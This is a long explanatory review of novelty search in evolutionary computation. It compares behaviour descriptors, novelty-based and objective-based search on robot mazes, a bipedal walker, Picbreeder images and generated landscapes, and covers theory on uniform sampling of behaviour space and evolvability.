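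The results from real mazes are less clear. Nobody can calculate prospects for evolving neural networks, so Kistemaker and Whiteson assumed that robots with similar final positions have similar prospects. They compared a descriptor of one position with a descriptor of eight, recorded every 50 time steps, and measured how strongly the earlier positions correlated with the last one. The two descriptors did equally well on the hard map, where the correlation was high, but the single position did better on the medium map, where it was lower. This could also explain why the 400-number descriptor succeeded. On the hard map, a robot's final position already indicates much of its route, so the extra numbers added little for the search to explore. The experiment doesn't rule out a contribution from NEAT's bias towards small networks.

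A third maze, shaped like a star, contradicted the prediction. Its correlation, 0.55, was only slightly higher than the medium map's, yet using a single position made the search much slower. Many robots got stuck in the star's narrow corridors, where different routes led to almost the same final position. Kistemaker and Whiteson suspect that a robot's whole route affected what its offspring could do. If so, their assumption about final positions failed in this maze. They report that their other mazes fitted the hypothesis. But they recognised the star as an exception only after seeing the result, and a designer has to choose the descriptor before the search begins.

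Their conclusion resembles Raisbeck and colleagues' objection. A good descriptor gives the same value to genomes with similar prospects, and prospects are defined by fitness, so a method meant to ignore fitness still relies on knowledge related to it. They add that finding a good descriptor may in general be as hard as solving the problem. That is true of the ideal descriptor, but the experiments on the hard map suggest that a search can often work with a much cruder one.

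### Rewarding rare task scores

The one advantage of using the task score as a descriptor is that nobody has to design anything. The version that solved the hard map in 11 of 40 runs closely resembles Hutter and Legg's fitness uniform selection scheme, which rewards unusual fitness values. A later method, Frequency Fitness Assignment, is similar but counts how often each fitness value occurs over the whole run.

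Weise, Wu and colleagues studied this method on strings of 0s and 1s in *Frequency Fitness Assignment* (2021). The simplest version keeps one string at a time and a tally for every possible task score. At each step, the program copies the string, flips one or more random bits in the copy and calculates the copy's task score. It then adds one to the tally for the original's score and one to the tally for the copy's score. The copy replaces the original if the tally for its score is no higher than the tally for the original's score. The program also records the best string it has seen, to report at the end, but doesn't use this record in selection.

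On Goldberg's three-bit problem, an ordinary search settles on 000, which scores 28. A search that uses frequency counts adds one to the tally for 28 at every step it spends there, so it soon moves on. It can cross the strings that score 0 as easily as any others, provided that score hasn't come up too often. Whether a score is good or bad doesn't affect the search, so replacing every score with a different number wouldn't change its behaviour, as long as distinct scores stayed distinct.

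This makes some hard problems easy. In one, called Trap, the score improves with every 1 added to the string, but the best string is all 0s. For an ordinary search that keeps one string, the expected number of evaluations grows exponentially with the length of the string. With frequency counts, the same search solved Trap in every run on strings of up to 333 bits. The number of evaluations appeared to grow no faster than about the cube of the length, though the experiments do not prove this bound. Weise and colleagues found similar gains on Jump, where strings with bad scores surround the best string, and on TwoMax, which has two peaks of nearly equal height.

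The method also worked on MaxSat, a problem of more practical interest in which the program sets true-or-false variables so that as many conditions as possible hold. With 50 variables and a limit of ten billion evaluations, the ordinary search failed in 2,775 of 11,000 runs, and the version with frequency counts never failed. With 250 variables, it failed in 86 of 11,000 runs.

Kistemaker and Whiteson's analysis suggests why rewarding rare scores works so well on these problems and so poorly in the maze. In Trap, Jump and TwoMax, the score depends only on how many 1s a string contains, and mutation is equally likely to flip any bit. Two strings with the same number of 1s therefore have the same prospects, and a descriptor that merges them loses no useful information. In the maze, robots at the same distance from the goal can have very different prospects because of the walls between them.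 But the success on MaxSat shows that the method doesn't need perfect symmetry.

However, the method was slower on easy problems, often by a factor that grew in proportion to the number of distinct scores. On the simplest test, where the goal is a string of all 1s, it would be between 50 and 450 times slower for strings of 1,000 bits, depending on the algorithm. The number of possible scores also has to be fairly small, since a tally is useless if no score comes up twice. On a wide plateau, where many strings share one score, the tally doesn't separate strings near the solution from those far away. Frequency counts didn't help two simpler algorithms on such plateaus. A third algorithm did solve them, apparently because it sometimes flips every bit at once, which turns the worst string in these problems into the best.

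### Descriptors that rely less on intuition

To avoid merging different behaviours, a designer can record nearly everything and hope that the record includes what matters. For robots, researchers have proposed comparing complete records of sensor readings and motor commands. Such a descriptor works for any robot, but it can make trivial differences look large. If two robots alternate between the same two movements, with one a step behind the other, their records differ at every moment even though the robots are doing the same thing.

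Raisbeck and colleagues favour a more compact general descriptor, which they call primitive behaviour. The program takes a fixed list of situations and records what each agent does in each of them. The distance between agents a and b is then:

d(a, b) = Σ w(s) · dist(a(s), b(s)), summed over the situations s in the list

Here a(s) is agent a's action in situation s, and w(s) is a weight. For the maze, this would mean feeding the same sensor readings into every network and comparing the outputs. With a suitable list, this descriptor contains all the information that any other description of the agent's behaviour could use. Raisbeck and colleagues acknowledge that their own objection still applies, because someone has to choose the list and the weights. The descriptor can also separate two agents that differ only in a situation neither ever meets. Conversely, two robots with nearly identical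 descriptors can end up at opposite ends of the maze because of one small difference at a junction.

Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2014), in *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics*, took a middle course. The experimenter writes a formal description of the task, listing the groups of things in it, the properties of each that can change, and a way to measure distances between them. A program derives the descriptor from this description by fixed rules. At each time step, it records the size of each group if that can vary, the average state of its members, how spread out they are, and how far the groups are from one another. The descriptor contains the average of each feature over the trial, its final value, and the length of the trial. The program rescales the features so that those with large values don't outweigh the rest.

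They tested this on three simulated tasks for teams of robots. In one, the robots had to leave through a gate that closed soon after the first of them passed. In another, they had to share a charging station with room for only one robot. In the third, three predators had to catch a prey. The rules produced descriptors of 21, 21 and 27 numbers, whereas the hand-designed descriptors for these tasks had four. Over 20 runs per method, runs with the hand-designed descriptors scored slightly higher on the gate and charging tasks, but the best robots evolved with each kind of descriptor did not look clearly different in their behaviour. Both kinds clearly beat selection on fitness alone.

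These results are encouraging, but they don't show that derived descriptors would work in pure novelty search. Gomes and colleagues selected robots on fitness as well as novelty because they expected novelty alone to do badly in large behaviour spaces. The fitness score could have made up for weaknesses in the descriptors. The formal description also still contains task knowledge. For the gate task, the feature most closely related to fitness was whether the gate was closing, and the program could record it only because the experimenters had listed it as a property of the gate.

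In one version, the program estimated which features were relevant by calculating the mutual information between each feature and fitness, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. It gave the more informative features more weight. The search then focused more on high-scoring behaviours, but the final scores improved significantly on only one of the three tasks. Because this version uses fitness to define novelty, on a deceptive problem it could give too little weight to a feature that matters only in the steps leading to the solution.

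Fixed rules that use averages also group different behaviours together when their averages match. A team with one fully charged robot and one nearly empty robot has about the same average energy as a team with two half-charged robots. If the solution depends on robots taking turns, the descriptor may not distinguish teams that do this from teams that don't.

### Learned descriptors and language models as judges

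A program can also learn a descriptor from observations such as camera images. One common method uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each image into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the image from them. Those numbers serve as the descriptor, so nobody has to specify the features in advance. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025) also uses a learned descriptor. However, an autoencoder keeps whatever helps to reconstruct the image, so a large shadow moving across the floor can take up more of the descriptor than a small switch that opens a door. The designer also still decides what to record, and the descriptor cannot capture anything that happened out of view.

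Researchers can compare texts, such as programs or exam questions, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces so that similar texts get similar lists. In *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026) combine embeddings with a model used to judge novelty. Their system, AC/DC, evolves a population of language models by merging the weights of existing ones. It also evolves a growing collection of tasks to test them on.

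The two populations need different descriptors. AC/DC records which tasks each language model solved. Dai and colleagues contrast this with an earlier system that compared models by their overall accuracy in a subject, so a model good at physics and a model good at biology could look the same if their science scores matched. The maze has the same problem when robots are compared by a single number, because robots on opposite sides of the goal can look alike. A list of individual successes separates the two specialists, but only if the tasks include both physics and biology.

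New tasks pass through a novelty filter. A large language model writes a task, including a description, the ability it measures, its estimated difficulty and an example. The program turns this text into an embedding and finds the three most similar tasks in the archive. A model acting as judge then sees all four tasks and decides whether the new one is "interestingly new". It is told to consider the subject, the difficulty, the abilities being measured and whether the tested model succeeded. The judge gives its reasons and answers yes or no. The system then checks that the tasks work, but only for those that got a yes.

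Dai and colleagues added the judge because embeddings can miss differences in meaning. Two tasks can share their structure and most of their wording but test different things. The judge can detect this, but it can't correct the opposite error. If an old task is essentially the same as the new one but worded very differently, the embedding may not place it among the nearest three, so it won't be given to the judge. The list of things to consider also reintroduces the designer's beliefs about which differences count, now written in ordinary English.

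It is hard to tell whether the judge's decisions are good. Late in one run, the tasks' spread through the embedding space was growing more slowly, but the system was still adding about as many tasks as before (71 at generation 45). Dai and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge detects new content that the embedding misses, but a judge that was too lenient would produce the same pattern. Separately, three expert reviewers rated 69% of a sample of generated tasks as unlike those in standard benchmarks, compared with 10% of tasks from the benchmarks themselves. This shows that the system writes unusual tasks, but the reviewers weren't asked whether each task differed from its neighbours in the archive.

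Dai and colleagues also ran the system without the novelty filter. They measured the share of benchmark questions that at least one model in a selected group could answer. Removing the filter lowered this share from 60.8% to 60.3% for groups of three models, and from 69.0% to 68.6% for groups of eight. Removing a different filter, which discards models that produce gibberish, lowered the share more in both cases. The novelty filter made little difference in this experiment, but it may matter more in longer runs, as the archive fills up and near-duplicates become more likely.

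## Novelty search tested against objective-based search

In their main test, published in 2011, Lehman and Stanley ran NEAT on the medium and hard maps and scored the robots by novelty, by closeness to the goal, or at random. The random scores provide a baseline for how often NEAT solves a maze when selection is random. Each method had 40 runs per map, with the same settings and limit of 250,000 evaluations.

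| Score | Medium map, runs solved | Medium map, average evaluations | Hard map, runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | – | 4 of 40 |

On the medium map, rewarding closeness to the goal led to a solution in every run, while random scores did so in about half. Novelty search still needed only a third as many evaluations as rewarding closeness. On the hard map, rewarding closeness did no better than random scores, so almost any sensible alternative would have looked good in comparison. Novelty search solved this map in 39 runs and random scores in 4, which is better evidence that rewarding novelty helps. The successful novelty runs took 35,109 evaluations on average.

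Lehman and Stanley also plotted where the robots ended up. Robots evolved with the task score clustered around the dead ends, while those evolved for novelty were spread more evenly across the maze. With either score, the robots that solved the maze usually took a direct route through it.

Other researchers got similar results. Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment in 2009 with an algorithm that started from random networks and did not group networks into species as NEAT does. Novelty alone again found solutions fastest. Woolley reran both maps 30 times in *Novelty-assisted Interactive Evolution Of Control Behaviors* (2012). On the medium map, novelty search averaged 22,116 evaluations and search by task score averaged 55,066. Search by task score solved the hard map in only 4 runs.

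The finding that novelty search produces smaller networks is less secure. On the medium map, the networks that solved the maze averaged 24.6 connections under novelty and 66.7 under the task score. Networks start with 22 connections, so the novelty solutions had hardly grown. Lehman and Stanley suggest that novelty search uses added complexity more efficiently. But NEAT keeps adding connections during a run, and the task-score runs lasted three times as long, which may explain the difference. In Woolley's rerun, the novelty solutions were larger, with 28.4 connections compared with 23.3 under the task score.

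### How falling can lead to walking

Lehman and Stanley wanted to know whether novelty search worked only in mazes, so they tried it on a simulated robot with two legs and no torso. The robot can move each hip in two directions and bend each knee. Its network has only two inputs, which register whether each foot is touching the ground, so it cannot sense that it is leaning. A trial ends after 15 simulated seconds or when the robot falls. Other researchers had made this kind of task easier by forcing the legs to move symmetrically or in rhythm, but Lehman and Stanley did not. The task score was the squared distance between the robot's starting and final positions.

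Across 50 runs of each method, the best robot from each run travelled an average of 4.04 metres with novelty search and 2.88 metres with objective-based search. The best gait covered 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with objective-based search. Only three objective-based runs produced a robot that got beyond four metres. Results with novelty search varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.57 metres, so many novelty search runs did no better than a typical objective-based run.

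The task score fails here because almost every early robot falls over immediately. The best-scoring robot is the one that falls farthest, perhaps by throwing itself forward, and its variants mostly get better at doing that. A robot that begins to swing its legs in a rhythm, which walking requires, may fall closer to the start and score lower. More than 40% of the task-score runs ended with a robot that took fewer than four steps.

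Novelty search rewards each new way of falling, even if the robot covers little ground. Once the search has found the easy falls, a robot has to stay up longer to do anything new. The descriptor, which lists the robot's position at each second, strengthens this effect. After a fall, the program fills the remaining entries with the place where the robot fell, so a robot that falls in the first second has the same position in all 15 entries. Each extra second on its feet gives it another entry that can differ from those of other robots. Novelty search found a rhythmic gait in 80% of its runs.

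However, the novelty score in this experiment also gave an advantage to robots that walked a long way. To match the task score, Lehman and Stanley squared the robot's displacement along each axis before comparing robots. Robots 1 and 2 metres from the start then differ by 3 (4 − 1), while robots 4 and 5 metres away differ by 9 (25 − 16). The novelty measure then squares these differences, so the same one-metre gap counts nine times as much for the farther pair. This advantage can't fully explain why novelty search did better, because the task score rewarded distance directly and did worse.

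Network size again differed greatly, with 87.5 connections under novelty search and 272.9 under objective-based search. Longer runs are less likely to explain the difference this time, because the task has no end point at which a successful run stops early.

### Generated mazes, evolved programs and robot swarms

To test more broadly than on two deliberately deceptive maps, Lehman and Stanley used a program to generate 360 mazes. It divided an empty space with a wall with one hole at a random place, then divided each half in the same way, up to a limit that varied from 2 to 50 walls. It placed the start and goal at random. The researchers picked four mazes for each length of the shortest route, from about 10 steps to 100.

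The researchers used genetic programming, which evolves small programs instead of neural networks. A program could turn the robot left or right, move it forward one square, and choose between two instructions depending on whether there was a wall ahead or whether the goal lay roughly ahead. The robot repeated its program for 200 time steps. They ran each method ten times on every maze, with a population of 500 and up to 600 generations.

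Novelty search solved significantly more of the mazes than selection by task score or random selection, and it kept its lead as the routes got longer. It also gained more from extra generations. All the methods did worse on longer routes, and they reliably solved hardly any of the mazes whose shortest route was more than 80 steps. These results make it unlikely that novelty search's advantage came from two unusual maps. However, the mazes were all scored by straight-line distance, which is a poor guide where there are many walls.

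Novelty search has had mixed results in genetic programming. It beat objective-based search on the artificial ant, a standard test in which a program steers an ant along a trail of food. Lehman and Stanley (2010), in *Efficiently Evolving Programs Through The Search For Novelty*, also found that it seemed less prone to bloat, the tendency of evolved programs to grow longer without working better. But Jundt and Helmuth (2019), in *Comparing and Combining Lexicase Selection and Novelty Search*, report that it had very little success at program synthesis, where the aim is a general-purpose program that gives the right output for each input. One likely reason is that a program can be wrong in far more ways than a robot can move around a maze.

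Evolving robot swarms is often difficult because evolution cannot get started. If no early swarm makes any progress on the task, they all score about the same, and selection has little basis for choosing between them. Novelty search can still distinguish between swarms that fail in different ways. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, tested it with NEAT in simulation. In one task the robots had to gather in a group, and in a harder one each robot needed regular turns alone at a charging station. Novelty search was especially good at getting evolution started. It found a wide range of solutions, some of them simpler than those from objective-based search. Where the task score was not deceptive, the two methods reached similar quality.

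### Picbreeder pictures as targets

If stepping stones rarely resemble the goal, then aiming at a picture should make it harder to reach. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested this with six pictures that people had already bred on Picbreeder. Each picture on the site is drawn by a small network of mathematical functions, which takes a point's coordinates and distance from the centre and returns a shade of grey. NEAT varies the networks.

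Woolley and Stanley kept the software but replaced the visitors with a score for resemblance to the target. The program compared each image with the finished picture by the shade of every pixel and the change in shade between neighbouring pixels. A perfect match scored 1, and anything above 0.75 counted as a success. They ran the search 20 times for each target, with up to 30,000 generations per run. The population was 150, ten times the size of Picbreeder's.

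| Target | Successful runs | Generations, re-evolved | Generations, original | Connections, re-evolved | Connections, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 of 20 | 3,774 | 1 | 23.4 | 5 |
| Crescent | 11 of 20 | 3,500 | 12 | 26.4 | 7 |
| Eye | 1 of 20 | 4,840 | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| Warp | 0 of 20 | – | 5 | – | 12 |
| Butterfly | 0 of 20 | – | 90 | – | 75 |
| Skull | 0 of 20 | – | 74 | – | 57 |

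The figures for re-evolved pictures are averages over the successful runs. NEAT can produce these pictures, because it produced them originally. The score could also guide a search in principle, and the difficulty was finding the right network structure. When Woolley and Stanley supplied that structure for the simple pattern and left only its five connection weights to evolve, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, half of them within about 135 generations.

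For about the first seven generations on Picbreeder, the Eye's ancestors looked nothing like an eye, so a resemblance score would have discarded them. In the one run that did match the Eye, the intermediate pictures resembled it all along. Woolley and Stanley argue that this is why the re-evolved networks are so large. The score rewards fixing one part of the picture at a time, and each fix adds a little more structure. Some of the growth may also come from NEAT having had thousands more generations to add connections.

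Woolley and Stanley argue that a better way of comparing images would not have helped, because a more accurate measure of resemblance would penalise the early ancestors even more severely. This is convincing for any score based on resemblance, but it doesn't cover a score for another property, such as symmetry, which an ancestor of the Skull could have had without looking like a skull. However, someone would have to know in advance that symmetry was the property to reward.

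The more serious problem is that Woolley and Stanley chose the targets after people had found them. Picbreeder users bred the Skull once, without aiming for it, and Woolley and Stanley say that breeding it again from scratch would be virtually impossible for a person. Novelty search would probably miss it too, though they didn't test this. They conclude that researchers should judge an evolutionary algorithm by whether it keeps producing interesting things rather than whether it can reach the same target repeatedly. That is a reasonable aim for Picbreeder, but it's little help to an engineer who needs a robot to get through a particular maze. Still, the study is strong evidence against using resemblance to the goal as a task score.

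### Would a better task score remove the advantage?

Straight-line distance ignores the walls, so one might expect a score based on the distance a robot still has to drive to do much better. Woolley tested something close to this in his dissertation. He placed waypoints along the correct route through each map and used this score:

f = n + (1 − d)

n is the number of waypoints the robot has reached, and d is the remaining fraction of the distance to the next one. A robot that has passed three waypoints and covered 60% of the distance to the fourth scores 3.6. The score no longer rewards a robot for entering a dead end, even one close to the goal.

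With the waypoint score, objective-based search solved the hard map in every run, up from 4 of 30 before, and novelty search lost its advantage. On the medium map, objective-based search took 22,594 evaluations on average and novelty search took 22,116. On the hard map, the averages were 26,954 and 33,320, a small difference given how much the runs varied. In these mazes, novelty search did better than search with a poor task score and about as well as search with a good one.

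How much this matters depends on whether anyone could have designed the better score. Kistemaker and Whiteson point out that rewarding intermediate steps is feasible only with strong prior knowledge. This is fairly easy for a maze, because a program with the map can calculate the driving distance to the goal from every point. Nobody has a comparable map for a walking robot, and novelty search is most useful in such cases.

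Surprisingly, the waypoint score, which contains the route, didn't clearly beat a method without that information. Woolley explains that the path through the maze differs from the path through the space of possible networks. A robot can get farther along the corridor than its rivals with a network that no small change will improve. He also had six people pick promising robots on a screen, while short runs of novelty search supplied new ones. They solved the hard map after 7,481 evaluations on average, so neither automatic score came close to the best possible result.

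Researchers can also strengthen objective-based search by keeping the task score and changing how the algorithm uses it. Lehman and Stanley's baseline was not naive, because NEAT's species already protect unusual networks. *Effective diversity maintenance in deceptive domains* went further and made variety among genomes a separate objective. This helped two-legged robots travel farther before falling, though rewarding fitness and novel behaviour together worked best. In the more deceptive maze, rewarding novel behaviour still helped, but rewarding variety among genomes didn't.

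Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023) posed a stronger challenge in *Objectives Are All You Need*. They divided a version of the maze into up to 64 regions and gave each robot a separate score for its progress toward the goal within each region. They chose parents by lexicase selection. For each parent, the program shuffles the list of scores, keeps only the robots that do best on the first score, then keeps the best of those on the next, and continues until one robot is left or the scores run out.

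Suppose the maze has just two regions, its left and right halves. One robot gets 100 units closer to the goal in the left half and stops there in a dead end. Another follows the long corridor, which takes it 40 units further from the goal in the left half and then 30 units closer in the right half. The dead-end robot has the higher total score, 100 to −10. Lexicase selection compares the robots on the right half first about half the time, and then the corridor robot wins by 30 to 0.

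In ten runs of each version, search with the single total score never reached the goal. The versions that divided the score by region did, and they improved as the number of regions rose. Dividing the score by time period worked about as well, even though those scores don't record where the robot was. The separate scores add up to the original one, so the search was trapped because the total hid robots that had made progress somewhere, not because of the objective itself.

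Boldi and colleagues compared this method with MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate found in each region of the behaviour space. Their method found the best solution faster, but they did not compare it with novelty search, so it remains unclear how the two would compare on the original maps. On program synthesis, where novelty search alone did so badly, Jundt and Helmuth combined it with an objective-based method, lexicase selection, and got significantly better results than with either method alone.

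Lehman and Stanley had warned readers not to conclude "that novelty search is 'better' than objective-based search". They concluded that a search can use many kinds of information besides distance from the goal. The later experiments support this, since waypoints, separate regional scores and novelty all got robots out of the same kind of trap.

### When variety is the product

Some tasks have no objective that could mislead the search, because the user wants a varied collection. People who design optimisers, for example, need test problems that differ in difficulty and structure. *Novelty-Based Generation of Continuous Landscapes with Diverse Local Optima Networks*, from 2026, uses novelty search to make them.

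Each test problem is a landscape built from many overlapping bumps, and the optimiser must find the highest point. The genome lists the height and width of every bump, 200 numbers in total for a two-dimensional landscape. The descriptor has only two numbers. The first measures how many separate peaks the landscape has. The second is the share of those peaks from which an optimiser that keeps jumping to higher peaks would end up on the highest. When this share is small, an optimiser can easily climb toward the wrong peak.

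Because there is no task score, the researchers compared novelty search with random sampling. Each method produced 10,020 landscapes per run. The researchers divided the descriptor space into 900 cells and counted how many contained at least one landscape. Novelty search filled more cells than random sampling in 2, 5 and 10 dimensions. Random genomes don't give an even spread of landscapes, because most combinations of heights and widths produce much the same structure.

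Two well-known optimisers, CMA-ES and differential evolution, almost always succeeded on some landscapes in the collection and almost never on others. Measurements of how the peaks connect predicted much of the variation in their success rates (R² between 0.64 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect prediction).

Novelty search on its own still filled only 20% to 40% of the cells in a typical run. The researchers then replaced three of the 20 random landscapes in the starting population with hand-designed ones: one with a single peak, one with many peaks leading up to one summit, and one with many peaks of nearly equal height. This raised the typical figure above 80%. A random starting population occupies a small part of the descriptor space, and the search had mostly explored the area around it.

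## What novelty search explores over time and when it fails

Under novelty search the population never settles, because a behaviour that scores highly in one generation scores less once other candidates behave the same way. Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) argue in *Novelty Search: A Theoretical Perspective* that, in the long run, novelty search behaves like uniform random sampling of the behaviour space, so the next candidate is equally likely to land in any two regions of equal size. Their account gives a rough way to estimate how long a search should take and helps explain why novelty search fails on some problems.

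### Random behaviours are not random genomes

A program can easily draw genomes at random, but most of them may behave in nearly the same way. Suppose the goal covers 1% of a maze's floor, but only one random network in 100,000 reaches it because almost all of them drive into the first wall. Finding the goal would take 100,000 evaluations on average with random genomes, compared with 100 if the program could draw finishing positions at random.

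Nobody can sample behaviours directly, because nobody knows in advance which genome produces which behaviour. As Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx point out, novelty search can sample only genomes. It spreads the resulting behaviours more evenly by breeding from candidates in rarely visited regions of behaviour space.

A formula from Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, shows how uneven the relationship can be. The genome is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each between −5 and 5, and the behaviour is one number:

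b = −5 · sin(2πx₁ / (11 − 1.8x₂))

A sine wave is flat near its peaks and troughs and steep in between, so random genomes give extreme behaviours more often than middling ones. Over whole cycles of the wave, about 20% of genomes land in the top tenth of the range and 6% in the middle tenth. Sampling behaviours uniformly would put 10% in each.

Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx checked that their model was consistent with a classic novelty search experiment. When Gomes and colleagues mapped the behaviours of their robot teams at the charging station, they found that selection on fitness had explored a narrow region, while every version that rewarded novelty had explored more evenly. Those versions also rewarded fitness, however, so they provide little evidence about whether novelty search alone ends up sampling uniformly.

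### How long it takes to find a goal

If the goal fills a fraction p of the reachable behaviour space, uniform sampling takes 1/p samples on average to hit it. A goal that fills 1% of the space takes about 100 samples, and one that fills 0.1% takes about 1,000. The chance of missing the goal n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so about 37% of runs would still have failed after 1/p samples. Reaching a 95% chance of success takes about 3/p samples.

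The search therefore takes longer in a larger space. Doubling a maze's length and width while leaving the goal the same size makes the search four times as long. Adding dimensions can lengthen it far more. If the descriptor has six independent numbers and a solution needs each of them to fall within a particular tenth of its range, p is one in a million.

This estimate leaves out the time a search needs before it can reach the whole space, which can be most of its running time. Lehman and Stanley's task score in the maze was 300 minus the distance to the goal, and it was always positive, so all the floor a robot could reach lay within 300 units of the goal. The goal was a circle with a radius of five units, so it filled at least (5/300)², or 1/3,600, of that floor, provided no wall cut into the circle. Uniform sampling would have needed at most about 3,600 evaluations on average, but novelty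 search took an average of 35,109 to solve the hard map. Most of those evaluations probably went into evolving networks that could get round the walls.

Bowman and Grindrod (2022), in *Desperately Searching for Something*, object that a search with an archive ought to do better than uniform random sampling, because random samples keep landing in places the search has already visited. The advantage is much larger when the aim is a varied collection than when it is one solution. Suppose the space has 100 equal regions. Random sampling takes 100 tries on average to hit a particular region, and a search that never repeated itself would take about 50. To visit all 100 regions, random sampling takes about 519 tries on average, and the search without repeats takes 100.

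Bowman and Grindrod studied searches that change a stored point at random and keep the result only if it lies far enough from every stored point. The aim is a net without large holes or crowding. *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge* describes simplified versions of novelty search similarly, as spreading out to cover the space while packing it efficiently. Bowman and Grindrod's nets grew more and more slowly because most parents came from the interior, where their offspring had no room. Choosing parents from recent additions sped up growth but left gaps. The nets also packed badly in higher dimensions. When each stored point sat at the centre of a ball as wide as the minimum spacing, the balls filled about 43% of the space in two dimensions and 0.5% in six. The best possible packings fill 91% and 37%.

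Bowman and Grindrod's methods assume that the program can place points directly in the space it is meant to cover. They describe the 2019 claim as being about the space of parameters, whereas Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx made it about behaviours, which the program can reach only by trying genomes. Both spaces become harder to cover as dimensions are added, but some of the shortcuts, such as placing points on a regular lattice, do not work for behaviours.

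### What the long-run account depends on

A search can sample a space uniformly only if the space is bounded. In an unbounded behaviour space, there is always a less explored region farther out, so the search has no final distribution to approach.

The archive, the distance measure and mutation also matter. In the spiral experiments, Salehi and colleagues ran four versions of novelty search without an archive, 20 times each. They measured distance either in a straight line or along the curve, and used mutations that either favoured the outside of the spiral or moved equally far in both directions. The population covered the whole spiral only when distance was measured along the curve and mutation was even. A designer can rarely arrange either in a real problem. Only a large archive made up for these biases, so a search with a small one may never come close to uniform sampling.

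Novelty search also assumes that similar genomes behave similarly. It breeds from a candidate in a sparse region because the offspring should land nearby. Chenu, Perrin-Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *Selection-Expansion*, compare novelty search with motion planning, in which a program builds a route by repeatedly extending points it has already reached. One planning method extends the points with the most distant neighbours, as novelty search does. Another picks a random target anywhere in the space and extends the point closest to it. The random-target method explored a simple maze faster. It also did better when Chenu and colleagues applied both rules to evolving behaviour, but only where small changes to a controller caused small changes in behaviour.

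In neural networks, small changes to the weights often cause large changes in behaviour. A slightly different weight can make a robot turn left instead of right at a junction and finish on the other side of the maze. Chenu and colleagues consider this the usual case, and found that performance in such cases depended strongly on which candidates each algorithm kept.

### Why novelty search favours evolvability

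Large jumps in behaviour can also help. Doncieux and colleagues define a candidate's evolvability as its ability to produce offspring that spread evenly across many different behaviours. In the sine formula, a genome with x₂ = 5 and one with x₂ = −5 can behave identically but differ greatly in evolvability. Changing x₁ by 1 can take the first from the lowest behaviour to the highest, while the second needs a change of 10, the whole range allowed for x₁.

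To measure evolvability, Doncieux and colleagues divided the behaviour space into equal cells, gave each candidate thousands of extra offspring and recorded which cells they landed in. These offspring took no part in the evolution. Reachability is the share of cells that received at least one:

R = cells reached / all cells

Uniformity compares how the offspring are distributed over the reached cells, P, with a perfectly even distribution over the same cells, Q:

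U = 1 − √(½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)), where M = (P + Q)/2

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. If P and Q are the same, U is 1. Reachability and uniformity are both necessary because one can be high while the other is low. Suppose there are ten cells and 100 offspring. If 50 land in one cell and 50 in another, uniformity is 1 but reachability is 0.2. If 91 land in one cell and one in each of the others, reachability is 1 but uniformity is about 0.26 (with logarithms to base 2).

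The team ran three simulations. One used the sine formula. In the hard maze, a two-wheeled robot had a network of fixed structure, and its behaviour was where it finished. In the last, a robotic arm with two joints pushed a ball around a square arena, and the behaviour was where the ball ended up. Each run lasted 1,000 generations, with 100 runs per method on the formula and 20 on each of the others. The team compared five rules for choosing which candidates survive:

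| Method | Which candidates survive |
|---|---|
| Novelty search, novel archive | The most novel; the archive gains the most novel offspring |
| Novelty search, random archive | The most novel; the archive gains random offspring |
| Distance to explored area | Those farthest outside the area already explored |
| Fitness | Those closest to a goal, or those that get the ball into it |
| Random | Random ones |

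In all three simulations, individual candidates had higher reachability and uniformity under both versions of novelty search than under any other rule. The populations as a whole soon reached nearly every reachable cell, and continued to do so after no new territory was left. Random selection also did this on the sine formula, so the maze and the arm are better tests. Rewarding distance from the explored area sometimes raised reachability at first, but then lowered it. Once candidates were at the edge, the survivors were those whose offspring stayed there.

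Doncieux and colleagues trace the effect to the changing novelty score. When many candidates have recently visited a region, its score falls and other regions score higher by comparison, including ones the search visited long ago. A family of candidates lasts only if its members can keep moving to regions that currently score high. As this explanation predicts, the survivors under novelty search were younger than those under the other rules and behaved less like their parents.

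They tested the explanation by freezing the score. After a normal run, they saved the archive and population, then restarted with random candidates, which sharply reduced evolvability. It recovered quickly when the reference used to score novelty continued to update, but stayed low when they froze it at the saved archive and population. Freezing the reference turns novelty into a fixed score, with peaks where a population can gather. The experiment doesn't show whether updating the archive or comparing candidates with the current population matters more, because freezing stopped both.

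These results also suggest how a search could come to resemble uniform sampling. If a parent scored 1 for both reachability and uniformity, each of its offspring would amount to a random draw from the whole behaviour space. Salehi and colleagues used a related idea to improve coverage of their spiral. They credited parents whose offspring landed in empty cells, and used that credit to choose which archived candidates to breed from again.

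Two earlier studies found the opposite, that novelty search produced less evolvable candidates than selection on fitness. One used mazes with narrow corridors, and the other used a two-legged walker. Doncieux and colleagues suggest that good behaviour in these tasks is too fragile. If almost every mutation makes a robot crash or fall, few offspring reach another sparse region, and selection has little variation to act on. The maze study also had a population of only 25. These explanations are plausible, but Doncieux and colleagues did not rerun either experiment to test them.

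Whether novelty search improves evolvability also depends on how evolvability is defined. *On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent Search* (2023) describes work by Ferigo and colleagues, who measure it by the average difference in fitness between parents and offspring. A robot whose offspring end up all over a maze could score well for reachability but badly on this measure, because most of the offspring may be worse at the task. Novelty search probably produces varied offspring, but they aren't necessarily fitter than their parents.

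Some evidence suggests that the variety is useful beyond the original task. Velez and Clune (2014), in *Novelty search creates robots with general skills for exploration*, took networks that had solved the hard maze under novelty search and tested how well they explored a new one. *AI-GAs* (2019) reports that the networks had learned general movement skills that transferred to new environments.

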